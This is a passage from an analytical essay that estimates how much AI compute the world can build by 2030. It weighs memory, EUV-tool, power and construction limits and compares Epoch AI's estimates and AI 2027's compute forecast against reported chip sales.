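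Forecasts differ on how long the shortage will last. Memory companies built few factories after losing money in 2023, and Patel expected no substantial new ones before late 2027 or 2028. Samsung expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to persist through 2028, as Joseph Chen (2026) reported in *Samsung*. SK Hynix said in October that it would last until 2030, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. By then, the company had committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 under long-term agreements, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Both companies benefit when customers fear a shortage and sign such contracts. Investors, however, had begun to worry about oversupply, as Sherri Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers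 expand*. A glut would remove the memory limit, but if it came from a collapse in AI spending, training runs would probably have stopped growing anyway.

### EUV tools as the ceiling

Patel argues that cleanrooms are a temporary problem and that by 2028 or 2029 the limit will be ASML's output of EUV tools, which both logic and memory factories need. He reasons from the number of times a tool has to expose a wafer. A 3 nm wafer goes through EUV exposure about 20 times, so the 55,000 wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin chips take 1.1 million passes. The other wafers, almost all of them memory, bring the total to about 2 million. A tool handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

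2 million ÷ (75 × 0.90 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 3.4 tools per GW of chips a year

Patel rounds this to 3.5. He estimates that factories already have 250 to 300 tools and expects ASML to deliver 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030, for a total of around 700. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives 200 GW of new AI chips a year. This assumes that every tool is used for AI chips, which Patel says will not happen.

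To convert the ceiling into H100e, the cooling has to come out of Epoch's 1,700 watts, because Patel's gigawatts exclude it. That leaves about 1,400 watts per H100, or 350 after a fourfold gain in efficiency:

200 GW ÷ 350 watts ≈ 570 million H100e a year

If chips were no more efficient than the H100, the result would be about 140 million. The higher figure also assumes that a gigawatt of 2030 chips needs as many EUV passes as a gigawatt of Rubin chips.

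The reconstruction of Epoch's median in the previous section implies output of about 200 million H100e in 2030. On these assumptions, AI would need 36% of the world's EUV capacity to reach that output, so the median is consistent with Patel's ceiling. At the top of Epoch's growth range, where the number of chips doubles every year, output in 2030 would be about 1.1 billion H100e, twice what all the world's EUV tools could support.

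The count of 700 is somewhat generous, since it includes tools delivered during 2030, which ASML would need months to reassemble and test at the customer's site. Counting only tools delivered by the end of 2029, the ceiling would be about 170 GW. The ceiling could also be higher than estimated, because Patel leaves out improvements in tool speed, and a new type of memory with vertically stacked cells could greatly reduce the number of passes around the end of the decade.

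Patel doubts that ASML could simply build more EUV tools, because each tool depends on thousands of specialised suppliers, including the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors in small numbers. He thinks chipmakers could return to 7 nm factories, which can work without EUV, if computing power becomes valuable enough. But a training run would then need more chips, and chips lose time whenever they exchange data.

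### Power, construction and finance still matter

Patel thinks the power problem is solvable because there are so many ways to generate electricity. Only three companies make the largest and most efficient gas turbines, but he tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-fired generating equipment, some of it based on aircraft or ship engines. Developers can also afford to pay more. A power plant that costs $3,500 per kilowatt instead of $1,500 would add about $3,400 per H100, or 8 cents an hour over five years, when running the chip costs about $1.40 an hour in total.

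The 200 million H100e that the central path implies for 2030 would need about 86 GW of new power that year. Patel says that over 70% of AI data centres are in the United States, so 24 GW of new power there in 2026 would mean about 34 GW worldwide. Yearly additions would therefore have to reach about two and a half times their 2026 level within four years. If AI used every EUV tool, data centres would need about 240 GW of new power a year, and power could become the tighter limit again.

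According to Epoch AI, new US power plants in 2024 waited an average of five years to connect to the grid, and a transmission line took about ten years to complete. Patel expects half of new data-centre capacity to have its own power supply by the end of the decade because developers want to avoid permits and connection queues, even though it costs more. Two utilities challenged Amazon's nuclear contract in Pennsylvania, arguing that it avoided shared grid costs, and Elon Musk's Colossus project in Memphis built a power plant across the state border because of regulatory trouble. Patel says developers can avoid such problems by going to places with lighter rules, such as rural Texas.

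A shortage of workers is harder to fix. A 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers, according to Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Dylan Patel. At that rate, 100 GW would take over 400,000 workers, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Dylan Patel agreed that this was a huge constraint, though he expects factories in Asia to assemble more of each data centre in advance. He also acknowledged that construction delays had kept several cloud companies from delivering all the capacity they had promised.

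The largest single sites are growing fast but are still far too small for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, reaching 760,000 H100e at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. Meta's Hyperion, the largest planned site on Epoch's list, would have 3.7 million H100e in January 2028. Finishing the run in 130 days would take six times Hyperion's capacity.

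Epoch AI argued in 2025 that construction times would slow the growth of computing power even if no input ran out. A lab can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a very large data centre takes two to three years, and building a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale therefore adds about a year between the decision to invest and the first returns, and investors would want to see those returns before paying for the next increase. OpenAI's computing power was worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the delays, Epoch expected it around 2035. This argument applies to a lab's total computing power, and Epoch thought that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if labs gave them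 a larger share of that total.

Some of these delays have turned out shorter than Epoch feared. In 2025, it wrote that Hyperion, at over 1.5 GW, would arrive in late 2029 or 2030. The 3.7 million H100e now due in January 2028 would need about that much power even at the efficiency Epoch expected for 2030. Investors have also been more willing to spend. SemiAnalysis forecast that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft would spend a combined $600 billion in 2026, three times what Epoch estimated the hardware for a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run would cost.

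Individual labs have less freedom than that total suggests. According to Patel, suppliers refused for about four months in 2025 to sign contracts with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay. They changed their minds after it raised $110 billion. Anthropic ordered less computing power than it might have used, to avoid the risk of bankruptcy, and then ran short.

Similar caution helps explain the chip shortage. About $1.2 billion of EUV tools can produce the chips for a $50 billion gigawatt data centre, so chip buyers could easily afford more tools. But ASML and its suppliers would have to expand years ahead of the orders, and few of them expect as much demand as AI companies describe. Chip suppliers have been through repeated booms and busts, and Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that the present expansion in memory could also end in overcapacity.

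## How do AI 2027's forecast and actual chip output compare with Epoch's estimate?

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario of how AI might progress through the end of 2027, also includes a figure of 100 million H100e. Its supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected that the world stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year.

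### How AI 2027 reaches 100 million

Dean split this growth into two parts, expecting the computing power per square millimetre of silicon to grow 1.35-fold a year and the total area of AI chips produced to grow 1.65-fold. The first rate is a historical trend from Epoch AI, which he checked against Nvidia's plans. He expected the Rubin GPU to be six times as fast as the H100 with about 2.4 times the die area, so each unit of area would be 2.5 times as fast after three years. Because Dean measured production by area, his calculation avoids the double counting that may affect Epoch's.

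For production, Dean looked at packaging and HBM. Capacity for each had reportedly grown 2.5-fold in 2024, and he thought both would double each year, beating the 60% growth that TSMC and SK Hynix had projected. He then divided by 1.2, because new packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make and more of them fail:

2 ÷ 1.2 × 1.35 ≈ 2.25

In Dean's yearly figures, the stock is 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million in 2026 and 100 million in 2027. Output in 2027 alone is 60 million. AI 2027's prediction that AI would automate AI research during 2027 hardly affects the chip forecast. Dean assumed that AI help with chip design would make the average 2027 chip 2.4 times as efficient as the H100, instead of 2.2 times. Without that help, output in 2027 would be 55 million.

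AI 2027 forecast that growth in chip production would slow after 2027, from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year, as AI chips began to use up TSMC's supply of advanced wafers.

### Two different quantities

Dean's AI 2027 forecast puts the world stock of chips at 100 million at the end of 2027, nearly three times the 36 million in the earlier reconstruction for the same date. Epoch's 100 million is the number that a single training run could use in 2030, or 26% of the roughly 380 million in the reconstruction for that year.

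The gap narrows by 2030. If chip production grows 1.25-fold a year after 2027 and efficiency 1.35-fold, computing power grows by a factor of 1.69. Applying that rate to the stock gives

100 million × 1.69³ ≈ 480 million H100e

at the end of 2030. This is a calculation, not a figure of Dean's, and it is probably too low, because his 1.25 describes yearly production. If output rises from 60 million by 1.69-fold a year, it reaches 288 million in 2030 and the stock reaches 660 million. The two results are 1.3 and 1.75 times the reconstruction of Epoch's median. That is fairly close agreement, considering that Epoch's range for production growth alone gives anything from 182 million to 1.7 billion. It is not independent confirmation, though, since Dean took his efficiency trend from Epoch and compared his starting figures with Epoch's 2024 report.

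The forecasts differ much more on how many chips one run could get. Dean expected the leading AI company's share of the world stock to rise from about 5% to between 15 and 20% by the end of 2027, and the company to use about 20% of its computing power for training runs. All its training runs together would then use 3 to 4% of the world stock, compared with Epoch's 26% for one run. Dean considered his forecast of how companies would use their chips more speculative than his forecast of production. Even a 4% share could be just enough for the historical trend to continue to 2030, since 4% of 480 to 660 million H100e is 19 to 26 million, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lasting 130 days needs about 22 million.

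### A later forecast with slower growth

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that the world's AI data-centre capacity will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. It lowers a 2025 projection by the AI Futures Project of 435 GW by 2030, on the assumption that a shortage of EUV tools will slow growth from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031.

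They tested the result against Dylan Patel's estimate of about 700 EUV tools, which they calculated could produce 780 to 870 GW of AI chips between 2026 and 2031. An increase of 340 GW would use about 40% of that, similar to the 36% that Epoch's median would require in 2030.

At about 550 watts per H100e, the average for a mix of older and newer chips in 2030, 370 GW would be about 670 million H100e. If the 370 GW figure is for the end of 2031 and the stock grows 1.25-fold that year, the stock at the end of 2030 would be about 540 million H100e. Both results may be a little high because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. According to Europe 2031, China has about 11.5% of the world's AI computing power measured in gigawatts but only 5% measured in H100e.

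This is close to the extension of AI 2027, as expected, because the forecast started with the AI Futures Project's numbers. The original 435 GW is harder to reconcile with it. Even if chips became no more efficient after 2027, 435 GW would power about 790 million H100e, so the AI Futures Project must have assumed a milder slowdown than Dean's 1.25-fold growth implies.

### What the industry has sold

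Epoch AI published its first total for chip sales, over 15 million H100e, on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. In May 2026, Epoch AI put total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e. Its quarterly figures add up to 6.9 million by the end of 2024, so the cumulative total nearly tripled in a year.

| End of year | Reconstruction of Epoch's median (million H100e) | AI 2027 (million H100e) | Estimated sales to date (million H100e) |
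|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | 6 | 18 | 20 |
| 2026 | 16 | 40 | about 50, projected |
| 2027 | 36 | 100 | |
| 2030 | 377 | 480 to 660, extended | |

AI 2027's forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right, and the difference of 2 million is well within the error of the sales data. Companies seldom disclose how many chips they sell, and most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for individual chips span a factor of about two. Epoch AI has also made large corrections to its estimates. According to its *Changelog*, it raised the estimated computing power of Google's TPUs by 36% in January 2026 and cut the estimated number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March. The March correction removed about 0.7 million H100e from the total.

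About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to install, or about 12 million if they take two. Both figures are below Dean's forecast of 18 million.

The reconstruction of Epoch's median was much too low for 2025, mainly because it starts from 2 million H100e made in 2024, while the sales data for that year add up to 5.3 million. Nvidia's H100s and H200s alone account for about 2.7 million of these. Epoch's simulation may have started higher, since the reconstruction is certain to match it only for 2030.

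Power use has not followed Dean's forecast as closely. He expected the 18 million H100e of 2025 to need 15 GW, or about 830 watts each. Epoch AI calculated that the 15 million H100e in its first release would draw over 10 GW for the chips alone, and data centres typically need about twice that. That comes to at least 1,300 watts per H100e, over 50% more than AI 2027 assumed.

### Growth in 2026

Quarterly sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, much slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

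Cumulative chip sales had reached about 12.6 million H100e by mid-2025, or slightly less after the Trainium2 correction. With the 2.6-fold growth over the following year given in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total would have reached about 32 million by mid-2026. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total would be about 50 million at the end of 2026, a quarter more than AI 2027's forecast of 40 million. Broadcom's TPU shipments fit this pace, rising from about 0.8 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025 to 2 million in the third quarter of 2026.

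Packaging accounts for most of the growth. TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, when it reached 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month, according to the analysts' figures Epoch AI uses. AsiaAI.FYI's estimate of 130,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026 would mean another 1.9-fold increase. Press reports of TSMC's 2026 statements give growth of either 80% or 90% a year. The lower figure is still well above the 60% TSMC planned in 2024 and not far below the doubling Dean assumed.

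Dean's allowance for manufacturing difficulty also looks reasonable. If CoWoS capacity rose steadily within each year, the wafer supply for chips sold in 2025 was roughly 2.2 times the supply for those sold in 2024. Sales in H100e grew about 2.5-fold, so each wafer carried 10 to 15% more computing power. Dean's figures imply 12.5% (1.35 ÷ 1.2). The sales data are too uncertain for the close match to mean much, but they don't suggest that his forecast was right only because two large errors cancelled.

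Dean was less accurate about wafers. He thought wafer supply was very unlikely to limit AI chips before 2028, but TSMC's 3 nm process was already in short supply in 2026. He had considered the 5 nm and 3 nm processes together, and large numbers of AI chips moved to 3 nm. The shortage has not yet clearly slowed sales, partly because chips take months to reach customers.

Chip output cannot keep growing at its recent rate of 2.5-fold a year until 2030. At that rate, it would reach about 1.3 billion H100e in 2030, more than twice the 570 million that all the world's EUV tools could support on Patel's figures. But Epoch's median, a world stock of 380 million in 2030, requires much slower growth. Starting from 50 million at the end of 2026, the stock would reach that level if yearly output grew by about 40% a year. If chips keep getting 35% more efficient each year, the area of silicon produced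 would hardly have to grow. Epoch's median now looks more like a cautious forecast than a central one.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) rates compute growth as "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the size of the largest training run. Progress on all the scenario's numerical predictions was at about 65% of the forecast rate. The AI Futures Project was grading its own work, but Epoch's sales data support its judgment on compute growth.

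### How much reaches one training run

The cloud and technology companies that buy most AI chips rent many of them out. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much computing power the five largest AI developers were using. The last column of the table below compares those estimates with the 16 million H100e that were probably running at the time.

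| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of operating stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

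Together these developers used less than 40% of the operating stock. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and AI for images, biology or robotics.

OpenAI's share of chips was a third of what Epoch had assumed for the leading developer, but the leading labs are gaining share quickly, as Dean predicted. OpenAI had 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024, or 5.6% of all chips sold by then. Its share rose to 8.7% a year later, a 1.55-fold increase, which is close to the 1.5-fold a year in Dean's forecast. Two more years at the same pace would bring it to about 21% at the end of 2027.

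Spending in 2026 suggests that the leading labs' shares are still rising. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and each dollar buys more computing power every year. Some of the gains come from other labs' compute. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100e that xAI (now SpaceXAI) had built for its own models.

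Training runs have used a far smaller part of the stock than these shares would allow. The largest known run is the one for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. If it lasted 130 days at 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision, it needed

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 11.2 million) ≈ 56,000 H100e

or about 112,000 at 16-bit precision. The industry had sold about 9.6 million H100e by March 2025, so the run used around 1% of the stock. A run a third as long would have used at most 4%. Epoch's 26% would have been 2.5 million H100e, more than OpenAI had for all purposes even at the end of that year.

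The small share did not hold training back. Fourfold yearly growth from Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 would give about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year later, and Grok 4 used three times that. Later growth is less clear. As of early 2026, the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no training run had used more compute than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It is unclear whether this conflicts with Epoch's figure for Grok 4, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. The AI Futures Project called its own uncertainty "extremely wide" because developers disclose so little. Models released later in 2026 may well have used more compute than GPT-4.5.

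If the largest runs did stop growing for a time, a worldwide chip shortage is not a good explanation. Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site to reach 1.1 million H100e in July 2026. Using the whole site for 130 days would provide about 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times as much as Grok 4's training run. Labs had other uses for their chips that produced results and revenue sooner.

But one run's share of the stock will have to rise if training compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the stock grows more slowly. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would take 3 to 6% of a world stock of 380 to 660 million H100e for 130 days. A lab with 10% of the stock would need between a third and 60% of its chips for that run. A lab with 20%, the share Dean forecast for the leading company, would need 17 to 30% of its chips.
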